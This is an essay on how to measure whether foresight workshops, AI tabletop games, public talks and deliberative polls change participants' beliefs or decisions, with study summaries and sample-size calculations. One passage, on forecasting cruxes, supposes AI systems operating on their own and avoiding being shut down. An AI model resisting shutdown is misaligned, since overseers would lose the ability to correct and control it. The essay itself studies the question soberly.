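Governments leave more records than companies, but researchers have not learned much from them. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reports a shortage of research on what scenarios influence. It attributes failures to a lack of support from key people and to scenarios that give policymakers irrelevant information or ignore the institutions they work in.

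Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro, who both worked on that review, also wrote a 2009 article on scenarios in public policy. They distinguished indirect uses, such as starting a debate or drawing attention to a problem, from direct uses, such as testing whether a policy would work in different futures. Indirect effects are hard to verify, since an official can claim one after almost any well-attended meeting. Direct effects are easier to check, because there should be drafts of the policy from before and after the test.

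The Netherlands would be a good place to look for such drafts. According to PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), several public bodies there regularly publish scenarios, and the government uses them in national water management, among other areas. Regular use overcomes one obstacle described by the European Environment Agency, that scenarios often have no secure place in the organisation. But it doesn't show that ministers decided differently because of the scenarios, since a ministry can consult them every time and still do what it had already planned.

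One of the few long follow-ups of participatory projects also comes from the Netherlands. In 2011 Jaco Quist and colleagues reported on three backcasting projects, on new protein foods, household nutrition and the shared use of rural land, that had ended five to ten years earlier. The protein and rural land projects had led to substantial further activity, such as research programmes and business projects, while the household nutrition project had led to very little. The researchers concluded that backcasting can have lasting effects, but not automatically.

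Research programmes and business projects are better evidence than participants' opinions, because other people can confirm that they exist. But nobody compared this topic with similar ones that had no backcasting project. Companies might have developed meat substitutes at the same pace without the project. The organisers may also have chosen the topic because interest in it was already growing.

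### What Brazilian mayors did after a 45-minute briefing

The strongest evidence that a meeting can change what officials do comes from a trial unrelated to foresight. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which was holding a convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a session on research into letters reminding people that their taxes are due. A local presenter explained what the letters said and how much they had increased payment in earlier trials. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came.

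Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations phoned the municipalities. They reached at least one official in 81% of them and asked whether the municipality sent tax reminders. In the control group, 31.7% of the answers were yes. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

The mayors who chose to attend were younger and better educated than the rest, so comparing them with the control group would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead used the random invitation to estimate the effect of attending. Their estimate implies that the share using reminders was only about 4 percentage points higher among all invited mayors, including those who stayed away, than in the control group. If the invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, the 38% who attended account for the whole difference, so the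 effect on them was about 10 points (4 / 0.38).

The margin of error is also about 10 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20. Hjort and colleagues analysed mayors and tax officials separately and found that they gave similar answers, which is reassuring because the officials had less reason to please the organisers. The session had no effect on two policies it had not promoted, online procurement and financial rewards for paying tax.

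The session also changed beliefs. The presenter had said that reminders raise tax payments by about 12%. The control group's guesses missed that figure by an average of 7 percentage points, and the session reduced the error by 1.4 points. Tax officials' guesses improved about as much as mayors' did, although the invitations had gone to the mayors. On this simple question, mayors seem to have been able to pass on what they had learned, whereas De Geus thought that people had to go through the early steps of a decision personally.

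In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result. But 28% did not change their estimates and 15% moved them away from the result, although rounding on the form may account for some of these cases. The experiment took only minutes, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

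The trial of reminder letters shows that elected officials can change a policy after a short meeting, and that researchers can measure the change without relying on anyone's memory of why they acted. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and Brazilian mayors have the power to introduce them. Neither the managers at Beta nor the doubting directors at the engine company had such an easy choice. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well.

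The mayors heard that a particular policy works now and did not explore any possible futures, so the session did not test foresight. Participants in a foresight workshop usually leave with several futures and no single recommendation, so an evaluator can't count how many adopted the advice. She would have to pick a decision in advance, such as whether a water company builds a reservoir or buys an option on the land. The experts in the freight workshops shifted towards flexible choices, like the land option, but only in their answers on a form.

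Hjort and colleagues' method of randomising invitations would transfer to strategy retreats more easily than their result. Executives who would refuse to let chance decide which retreat they attend may accept random invitations to an optional one. Recruiting enough companies would be difficult. Hjort and colleagues needed 1,818 municipalities to get an estimate only just distinguishable from zero. A trial with 40 companies, half of them invited, would reliably detect only an effect of about 40 percentage points, even if every invited company came.

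## Exercises about AI and what they have been shown to change

Nobody seems to have tested an exercise about AI as rigorously as Hjort and colleagues tested their session for Brazilian mayors. The role-play exercises most resemble foresight workshops, but almost all the evidence about their effects comes from the people who run them. A public talk, a forecasting project and several public panels have produced better measurements.

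### Role-play exercises

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to develop advanced AI, grew out of work at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a session usually lasts about four hours, with four to twelve players acting as political leaders, their advisers and technology executives. One of its aims is to make "radically transformative" AI feel more plausible. The term means AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

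In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each round represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and decides how to use its research effort. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others are doing, and can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides how the world changes, sometimes by rolling a die, and tells the players.

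*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024; published in *Futures* in 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, but otherwise relied on memory.

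They write that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible". In their experience, players start to take transformative AI seriously, become humbler about planning and realise how uncertain the pace of progress is. They stress that these are impressions from talking to players during and just after the games.

The game's design may explain some of the change in players' concerns. In early rounds, players mostly worried about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they moved on to catastrophes. AI becomes far more powerful as the game goes on, so anyone who ignored catastrophes would be playing badly. Players may have been no more worried after the game than before it.

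The designers also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. Like the freight experts who spent a morning on one scenario, players may come to expect a future only because they have just spent four hours playing it out.

Many players already knew the subject. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Such players may have had little to learn about AI's dangers, but they could still have learned how governments and companies might react to them.

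The clearest changes of mind in the paper are among the facilitators, who became more worried that a race could lead to war and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Similarly, a practitioner of environmental workshops told Poskitt that facilitators often learn more than participants. But the facilitators of the AI games also decide the results of players' actions. If a facilitator thinks races are dangerous and rules accordingly, the results will tend to support that view.

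CSER reports that the organisers survey players before and after the exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a separate paper on the results, but as of December 2026 it does not seem to have appeared. By comparison, researchers have published a large survey of World Climate players.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published a scenario called *AI 2027*, has run a tabletop exercise more than 30 times. Its *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people that begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has built an AI that writes code better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a few end in world war. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

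The organisers say the exercise has helped their own thinking and that many participants found it helpful too. These reports are no more informative than a satisfaction form, and no participant survey seems to be public. Every game starts with the superhuman coder already built, so playing can't help anyone judge whether it will exist by April 2027.

The AI Futures Project offers at least $250 to anyone who changes its view of an important forecast enough that it would have written its scenario substantially differently. A list of these payments would be better evidence of changed beliefs than most organisers have, although it would cover the organisers' beliefs rather than the participants'.

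A newer format, violet teaming, combines looking for ways to misuse a technology ("red teaming") with looking for ways to protect it ("blue teaming"). *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI for biosurveillance, the monitoring of people and the environment for dangerous organisms. Groups of four or five experts spent about an hour in each of three roles. They proposed a useful AI tool as defence advisers, considered as attackers whether the tool would help them cause harm, and then worked out as officials how to introduce it safely.

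When the groups played attackers, they concluded that the tool would make a biological attack more complicated, and that someone would more likely misuse it to create false alarms that would distract from a real attack. One group proposed phoning the laboratory to check alarms. In another case, policy experts pointed out that a proposal needed legal powers the agency did not have, and the proposal changed.

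The organisers saw this decision change instead of asking people whether they had changed their minds, but the decision was made in a fictional scenario. They report no survey of participants and no comparison with an ordinary discussion, in which the same policy experts would probably have noticed the missing powers too. Batalis and colleagues think the method may correct wrong intuitions about risk, but to show this they would have needed to record those intuitions beforehand. They describe the paper as lessons from a pilot, not a systematic evaluation.

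### An evening talk on extinction

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human goals better than other kinds of AI would because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

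*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a talk with a discussion, rather than a workshop. Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoints to calculate averages.

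Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 (61%) stayed in the same range. Some of the 54 may still have shifted slightly, since 45% and 55% fall in the same range.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
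| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is what one would expect if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. This is possible, but only two experts moved. Even if experts were as likely to move up as people with a great deal of familiarity (22%), there would be an 8% chance that none of the ten would move up.

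Participants also answered the familiarity question only after the event. Those who found the talk eye-opening might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, and those who were unimpressed might have decided that they already knew the material. This would produce a similar pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

The paper reports that the results are 3,734 times likelier under the best-fitting hypothesis than if upward and downward moves were equally likely. This ratio exaggerates the evidence because the researchers chose the hypothesis after seeing the results. For the two experts who moved down, the same method gives a ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of a real fall, even though two moves in random directions would both be downward a quarter of the time. Giving equal weight to every possible share of upward moves yields about 590 to 1 for the whole audience and 1.3 to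 1 for the experts. There is therefore little doubt that the audience's answers shifted, but almost no evidence on whether the experts' did.

It is less clear why the answers shifted. There was no control group, although outside events are unlikely to have changed many minds in an hour. A demand effect is a bigger concern, because people had just listened to an author argue that AI could kill everyone when he and his host asked them how likely that was. The poll's anonymity reduces this concern, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may still have felt pressure to give a higher figure.

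Forty of the 129 people who took the first survey didn't take the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4 (6.4 × 89 / 129). There was also no later survey, so we don't know whether the rise lasted. After the weekend in Dallas, most of the shift in policy opinions faded within ten months.

The audience was also atypical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

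People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had known little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs and felt clearer about the subject. But feeling clearer is weak evidence of understanding, since Kuhn and Sniezek's students also became more confident after reading a scenario that described only one way the future might go.

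### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more demanding exercise in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which it defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts in relevant subjects. The 11 "sceptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

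For eight weeks, sceptics and concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Among sceptics, the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while among concerned participants it fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned participants' median was still about 167 times the sceptics', down from 250 times at the start.

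Even this small change was partly due to causes other than the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The institute had no control group, so it could separate the effect of this attention from that of the arguments only by asking participants.

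Each side understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well, both during the project and in later surveys. They also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that ought to change people's minds about the longer term. For example, suppose a concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average out to her present 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as they must if she is consistent.

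Even good cruxes were likely to reduce disagreement only slightly. One of the best was whether AI systems would be able to operate on their own and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

Much of the disagreement was about the more distant future and how to reason about it. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future, so they could understand one fully and still not be persuaded by it.

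The two groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included huge falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The median sceptic put the probability of such severe harms from AI at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. A good part of the original gap was therefore about when AI would cause damage and how severe it would be.

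Argument can change minds about AI. At Harvard, the people who knew little about the subject changed their views most. The institute, however, chose people because they disagreed strongly, and most of them had presumably thought about the subject before. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because Kestin and Soares also counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and told their audience to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies.

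The project followed a tournament in which the institute asked specialists and superforecasters about several threats to humanity. The tournament's report, published in July 2023, also described large disagreements between the two groups.

### Whether the new belief is more accurate

A workshop improves a participant's beliefs only if it makes them more accurate. Suppose a workshop raises a participant's probability that an AI system will pass a certain test next year from 30% to 50%. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her error falls from 0.49 to 0.25 if the system passes, but rises from 0.09 to 0.25 if it fails. On average, the change reduces her error only if the true chance is above 40%, halfway between her two estimates. A survey at the end of the workshop would measure the 20-point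 shift but not whether it made her more accurate.

Keeping the same beliefs can also be a mistake. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the institute's earlier tournament as evidence that experts and professional forecasters had underestimated what AI would be able to do, even though other forecasts had proved far too low a year before. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

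Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so this makes their steadiness look less like good judgement. But it doesn't show that their estimate of the risk of catastrophe was too low. Both sides expected events before 2030 to settle little of their disagreement about 2100. A sceptic can admit to underestimating AI progress and still think that killing everyone would be very difficult, even for a very capable AI.

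People's forecasts can also become more accurate for poor reasons. The designers of Intelligence Rising chose a pace of progress that they thought was too fast, and were surprised when actual progress roughly matched it. Players who left expecting faster progress were probably more accurate as a result, but the game had given them no evidence for that expectation. If progress had stalled in 2021, the same game would have made their forecasts worse.

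The Harvard audience presents a similar problem, because anyone who went to hear the author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a good idea of which way the talk would push them. People who weigh evidence fairly can't know in advance which way it will move them. The audience's average estimate moved further from that of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. This doesn't prove that the audience was mistaken, because the researchers' question did not mention unimpeded development and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Nobody can check either group's answers yet.

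Participants can still make predictions that can be checked sooner. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an exercise in which each person wrote a five-stage account of the path from the present to superintelligence, then discussed it in a group of three. They asked each other when they would expect superintelligence if another member's scenario came true up to a certain stage. By answering, participants committed in advance to what would change their minds. If the early stages happen, their later views can be compared with those answers.

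### Public panels on AI

Most public panels on AI discuss values and rules, which often have no correct answer for participants to move towards. Some of the largest have been deliberative polls run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using much the same method as America in One Room.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. They met online in 166 small groups, according to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. A control group of 1,108 people only answered the surveys.

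One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their experience, even without telling them. Participants rated it from 0 to 10. The control group's changes below were calculated from the published figures, with small differences due to rounding.

| Country | Participants, before → after | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
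| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Participants became less keen on the idea in all four countries. But in Germany, people who had not taken part also became less keen, by about half as much. Without this control group, the researchers would have reported a German effect of 0.91 points (p < 0.001). Subtracting the control group's change reduces the effect to 0.46 points, which is not statistically significant.

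Participants differed significantly from the control group on seven of the 36 proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. That is 30 of 144 tests, and only about seven would be significant by chance if the weekend had no effect, so the event almost certainly changed some opinions. The American result is weak on its own, because four or more of 36 tests would be significant by chance about one time in ten, if answers to different questions were unrelated.

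Everyone in both groups had said they were interested in taking part, which makes the comparison fairer than one between volunteers and the general public. But only 39% of the people invited to the event took part, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey, so the participants were a more select group. The lab sent the second survey only to invited people who had attended, so it could not compare everyone invited with everyone in the control group. Hjort and colleagues did make that comparison with their mayors.

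In Germany, the two groups also differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, whereas chance alone would produce about two such differences. Five of the eight German effects were on those 13 proposals, and in all five the participants moved towards the control group's starting position. In the largest effect, participants' support for chatbots that take information mainly from national organisations rose by 1.01 points relative to the control group, but they had started 0.70 points lower. Part of that rise may be an initial chance difference evening out.

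The demand effect probably doesn't explain the main result. A chatbot company arranged the event, yet participants became less willing to let chatbots use their conversations without telling them, which the company is unlikely to have wanted. The demand effect could explain more of the rise in the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact. The rise ranged from 4.1 percentage points in Brazil to 8.8 in Spain, without subtracting changes in the control group. Participants also became more aware of at least one fault in chatbots. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

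Many participants who had no opinion beforehand formed one. Before the weekend, 19% of the German participants did not know whether chatbots made for amusement should favour unpredictable and edgy answers. Afterwards, only 5% did not know. The share in the middle of the scale rose from 17% to 24% and the share in favour from 42% to 48%, while opposition hardly changed. An average of the ratings would leave out much of this change, because "don't know" answers have no value on the scale from 0 to 10.

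In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on rules for AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care. The proposals came from Colorado's consumer AI act. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 people. The national poll could reliably detect a difference between participants and controls of about d = 0.26, which is fairly small, but the Colorado poll could detect only differences of about d = 0.51 or more. A lack of significant changes in Colorado would therefore be weak evidence that participants there had kept the same views.

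A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes participants as comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks and cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. These views are useful to a company designing an agent, whether or not the discussion changed anyone's mind.

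*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compares three ways of using AI to collect opinions on policy without bringing participants together. In the first, a participant joins a discussion with AI agents that represent the public, governments and companies. In the second, an AI agent interviews the participant and then speaks for them in such a discussion. In the third, the participant only talks to an AI agent that writes the policy. Each participant tried all three in a random order, on different topics, and answered surveys before and after each. The random order helps separate the effect of each method from the effect of practice, which the workshops in Yahaba could not do. But if answers shifted equally after all three, it would be hard to tell whether the AI had changed people's minds or they had just thought about the topic for longer.

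### What companies did with the results

The forum on AI agents involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, so its results at least reached companies that could act on them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises what participants wanted and calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect. It doesn't name any product or policy that Meta changed because of the forum.

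Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which she listed as security, privacy and safeguards. Those may well be the right priorities, but a panel that supports what a company was already doing gives it no reason to decide differently. The panel's advice was also fairly easy to accept, since few companies would argue against safeguards in general, whereas requiring a user's approval before every payment might drive customers away.

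In the 2023 forum, participants in all four countries turned against chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user, and large majorities favoured letting people see and delete their chat history. These results allow a more specific test, because an outsider could compare Meta's settings and privacy notices from before and after the forum to see whether they moved closer to what participants wanted. Regulators or competitors might have caused any such change, so it would help to know what Meta had planned before it consulted participants.

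## How an AI governance exercise could test its own effect

Suppose an organisation runs a one-day tabletop exercise for government officials about an AI emergency, and wants to know whether it changes what they believe or do. Researchers have already used all the methods the organisation would need, though nobody seems to have combined them for an exercise about AI. The hardest part would be finding enough officials to take part.

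### A design for a one-day exercise

The organiser recruits more officials than she can seat and lets chance divide them into three groups.

| Group | A week before | On the day | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Survey | Briefing, exercise, survey and budget choice | Survey and second choice |
| Briefing only | Survey | Briefing, survey and budget choice | Survey and second choice |
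| Waiting list | Survey | Survey and budget choice | Survey and second choice, then the exercise |

Comparing the exercise group with the waiting list shows the effect of the whole day. Comparing the exercise group with the briefing group shows what playing adds to reading, which matters because a briefing costs much less.

The waiting list also addresses the ethical concern about withholding a programme from a control group. *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight* (Gardner, Barela and Bontoux, 2024), a guide for the Association of Professional Futurists, lists this among the issues evaluators have to consider. Everyone on the waiting list eventually gets a place, and if places are scarce, somebody would have had to wait anyway. However, they must wait more than six months, during which some will change jobs and others will hear about the exercise from colleagues who took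 part.

The budget choice should have real consequences. Each department could agree beforehand to set aside 100 hours of staff time. Every participating official would privately choose how to divide those hours among five projects, such as an AI incident plan, flood planning and a backlog of licence applications. The organiser would then draw one official's answer at random from each department, and the department would carry it out. Since any answer might be drawn, officials have a reason to take the choice seriously. Choices made at the end of the workshop may still reflect temporary enthusiasm, so officials would divide a second batch of hours at the follow-up.

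Before the first workshop, the organiser publishes the questions, the one that matters most and how she will analyse the answers.

### A rise that was probably a recovery

Participants have to take the first survey before they do anything else. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when they take it later. The Microsoft team ran a training day for 388 employees of the retailer Gap, all of whom could use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

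Employees first worked in pairs on a plan for adopting AI. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Many of them couldn't connect. Everyone then received training and wrote a second document alone. Trainers gave the first half a standard lesson on Copilot's features and taught the second half to treat AI as a "thought partner".

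The researchers measured beliefs about AI after the pair task and again after the second document. On a five-point scale, belief in exploring and experimenting with AI rose by 0.26 points in the "thought partner" group and fell by 0.02 in the other group. But the "thought partner" group had started with less favourable beliefs overall (d = 0.34), apparently because the pair task had gone badly. After adjusting for starting levels, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between the groups. They conclude that the employees' beliefs were probably returning to their level that morning.

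Farach and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment is not conclusive, because the starting level was partly a result of the experiment. A survey before the pair task would have shown whether beliefs had fallen. A tabletop exercise could easily repeat the mistake. If officials lose control of a simulated crisis in the morning and repair the damage in the afternoon, surveys at noon and at the end may show growing confidence in governments, even though the officials are only as confident as they were before the exercise.

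The same study shows why the organiser should choose her main question in advance. The researchers planned to compare the groups' average scores on the second document, but these did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). An AI grader had given 68% of the documents full marks, leaving little room for a difference. The researchers then compared the share with full marks, which was 77% in the "thought partner" group and 62% in the other (p = 0.02). They acknowledge that they chose this test after seeing the scores and had not registered the study beforehand.

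Even the second result could be due to dropout, since only 87 of the 194 people in the "thought partner" group handed in a document, compared with 123 of 194 in the other group. The "thought partner" group also worked only in the afternoon, and the other group only in the morning. A small pilot would have shown that the marking was too generous, and running both versions in each session would have removed the difference in timing.

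### High ratings and lost ideas

*Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, by Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026), describes 90-minute sessions on digital signs that 31 people attended at a Japanese science museum. Participants spent half an hour imagining how future cities might use such signs. They discussed their ideas in small groups, and facilitators turned the discussions into prompts for an AI image generator.

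Afterwards, participants rated 22 statements from −3 to +3, and every average was positive. The statement that the day had broadened their imagination of future technologies averaged 2.26. However, nobody had asked participants comparable questions beforehand, and there was no control group. Kubota and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not establish how particular concerns changed.

In the recordings, several people in one group wanted signs that would help in a disaster, for example by giving news of missing people. The facilitator included this in the prompt, but the image mostly showed roads, and the conversation moved to roads although nobody had decided to drop the disaster ideas. A participant who asked "Is the park somewhere else?" made no further recorded contribution. In another group, people saw their own proposals combined into a city covered in screens and disliked it,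 and one said the discussion had changed their thinking.

An organiser of AI exercises could record the discussions as well, then check which concerns from the first survey participants raised and which they didn't. This comparison could explain a disappointing result or cast doubt on an impressive one, but it wouldn't measure the average effect on beliefs.

### How many officials it would take

Suppose the organiser wants to detect an effect of d = 0.3. If officials' estimates of the chance of a serious AI incident have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is a shift of 6 points. With a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of people needed in each group is

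n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / 0.09 ≈ 175.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

The organiser also has to allow for officials in the same workshop influencing each other, as the freight experts may have done. If each workshop has 12 people and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, she must multiply the 175 by 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. She then needs about 366 people per group, or 31 workshops.

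The figure of 0.1 is a guess with some empirical support. Farach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between the scores of employees who had worked in the same pair. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | People per group | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.3, correlation 0.1 | 366 | 31 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 558 | 47 |
| Larger effect (d = 0.5) | 132 | 11 |
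| Smaller effect (d = 0.15) | 1,464 | 122 |
| d = 0.3, adjusting for answers to the first survey | 187 | 16 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between officials' first and later answers. The first answer then explains about half the variation in the later one (0.7² = 0.49), so the organiser needs only about half as many people. Adding the first survey is probably the easiest improvement she can make.

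She could also need fewer people and workshops, because people on the waiting list answer alone and don't influence each other. If only the exercise group needs the correction for that influence, about 270 people per group and 23 workshops are enough. But if a fifth of the officials ignore the six-month survey, she has to recruit a quarter more. She also has to give the waiting list its promised workshops, which roughly doubles the number she runs.

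The comparison with the briefing needs the most workshops. If reading the briefing produces half of the effect, playing adds only d = 0.15, and she would need 122 workshops to detect it.

These numbers are large but plausible. The AI Futures Project and the organisers of Intelligence Rising have each already held about as many sessions as the exercise group would need, though without a waiting list for comparison.

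### What a single organiser can do

Most workshops are closer in size to the one in *Engaged AI Governance*, by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026). Eight employees of an AI startup met for 90 minutes in November 2025 to work out how to comply with 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, led the session with an outside co-facilitator.

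The employees rated the same eight statements before and after, such as whether governance requirements improve product quality. One wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competes with product quality for time and resources. They put their names on forms that a colleague would read, so they may not have been fully candid. Even if they were, a comparison with only eight people can reliably detect only a change of about one standard deviation or more (2.8 / √8). Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also warn that the change in attitudes may not last.

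For the next eight weeks, the researchers tracked what the company did about three of the requirements. Two developers spent about 32 hours installing a system that logs what the AI does. Checking whether users know they are dealing with AI took two hours, and diagramming the software took eight. This follow-up is the better part of the study because hours worked are harder to exaggerate than attitudes. An AI exercise for officials could track staff time in the same way.

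Hours still don't show what the workshop caused. The developers already wanted the logging system because it would help them trace customers' errors. They saw almost no value in the diagrams beyond compliance, but helped produce them anyway.

Even a single company could run a better test by discussing only seven of the 14 requirements, chosen at random, and then comparing the hours spent on those seven with the hours spent on the rest. Fourteen requirements are too few to reveal a modest effect, but several companies could combine their results. Discussing one requirement may also change how much time goes to another.

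Organisers of tabletop exercises could pool data too, provided they agree on the questions, the scale and the date of the follow-up. An organiser who holds four workshops a year would take nearly eight years to reach 31 workshops, but eight such organisers could do it in one year. Each of them has to randomise, because pooling thirty groups of self-selected volunteers would make the estimate more precise but leave it biased. They also need to commit to sharing their results before seeing them, or the disappointing ones will go unreported.

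The organiser could also randomise which scenario each person receives, as experts in the freight study accepted. Nobody would have to wait or miss anything. Half the players could read a scenario in which AI companies cooperate with regulators and half one in which they don't, with everyone answering the survey before talking. Because the players wouldn't yet have influenced each other, the analysis would need little correction for which workshop they attended. To detect an effect of d = 0.6, which seems possible with two sharply contrasting scenarios, the organiser would need 44 readers of each, or eight workshops. This would measure how much the choice of scenario matters, but not whether the exercise as a whole has any effect.

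### What the profession advises

Futurists know that they evaluate their work too little. For the *APF Foresight Evaluation Task Force Report*, Gardner, Abdullah and colleagues (2022) surveyed the roughly 500 members of the Association of Professional Futurists and received 117 replies. About 35% of the obstacles to evaluation that respondents named concerned resources such as staff time and money, and another 10% concerned clients' lack of interest in what a project achieved. The task force wanted the share of members who evaluate their work to rise from 30% in 2021 to 75% within three to five years. Members who answer a survey about evaluation are probably keener on it than most, so the true share in 2021 may have been below 30%.

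The report says randomised trials are "not ideal for complex, uncertain foresight activities and programs". It suggests evaluating work that supports strategy with a qualitative case study, and work on a shared vision by checking whether departments act more coherently afterwards than before. That is reasonable for a national foresight programme, which happens once and changes as it goes along, but less convincing for a one-day exercise that organisers repeat dozens of times with much the same rules. Officials are also subject to many other influences, which is a reason to randomise, since chance spreads those influences evenly across the groups.

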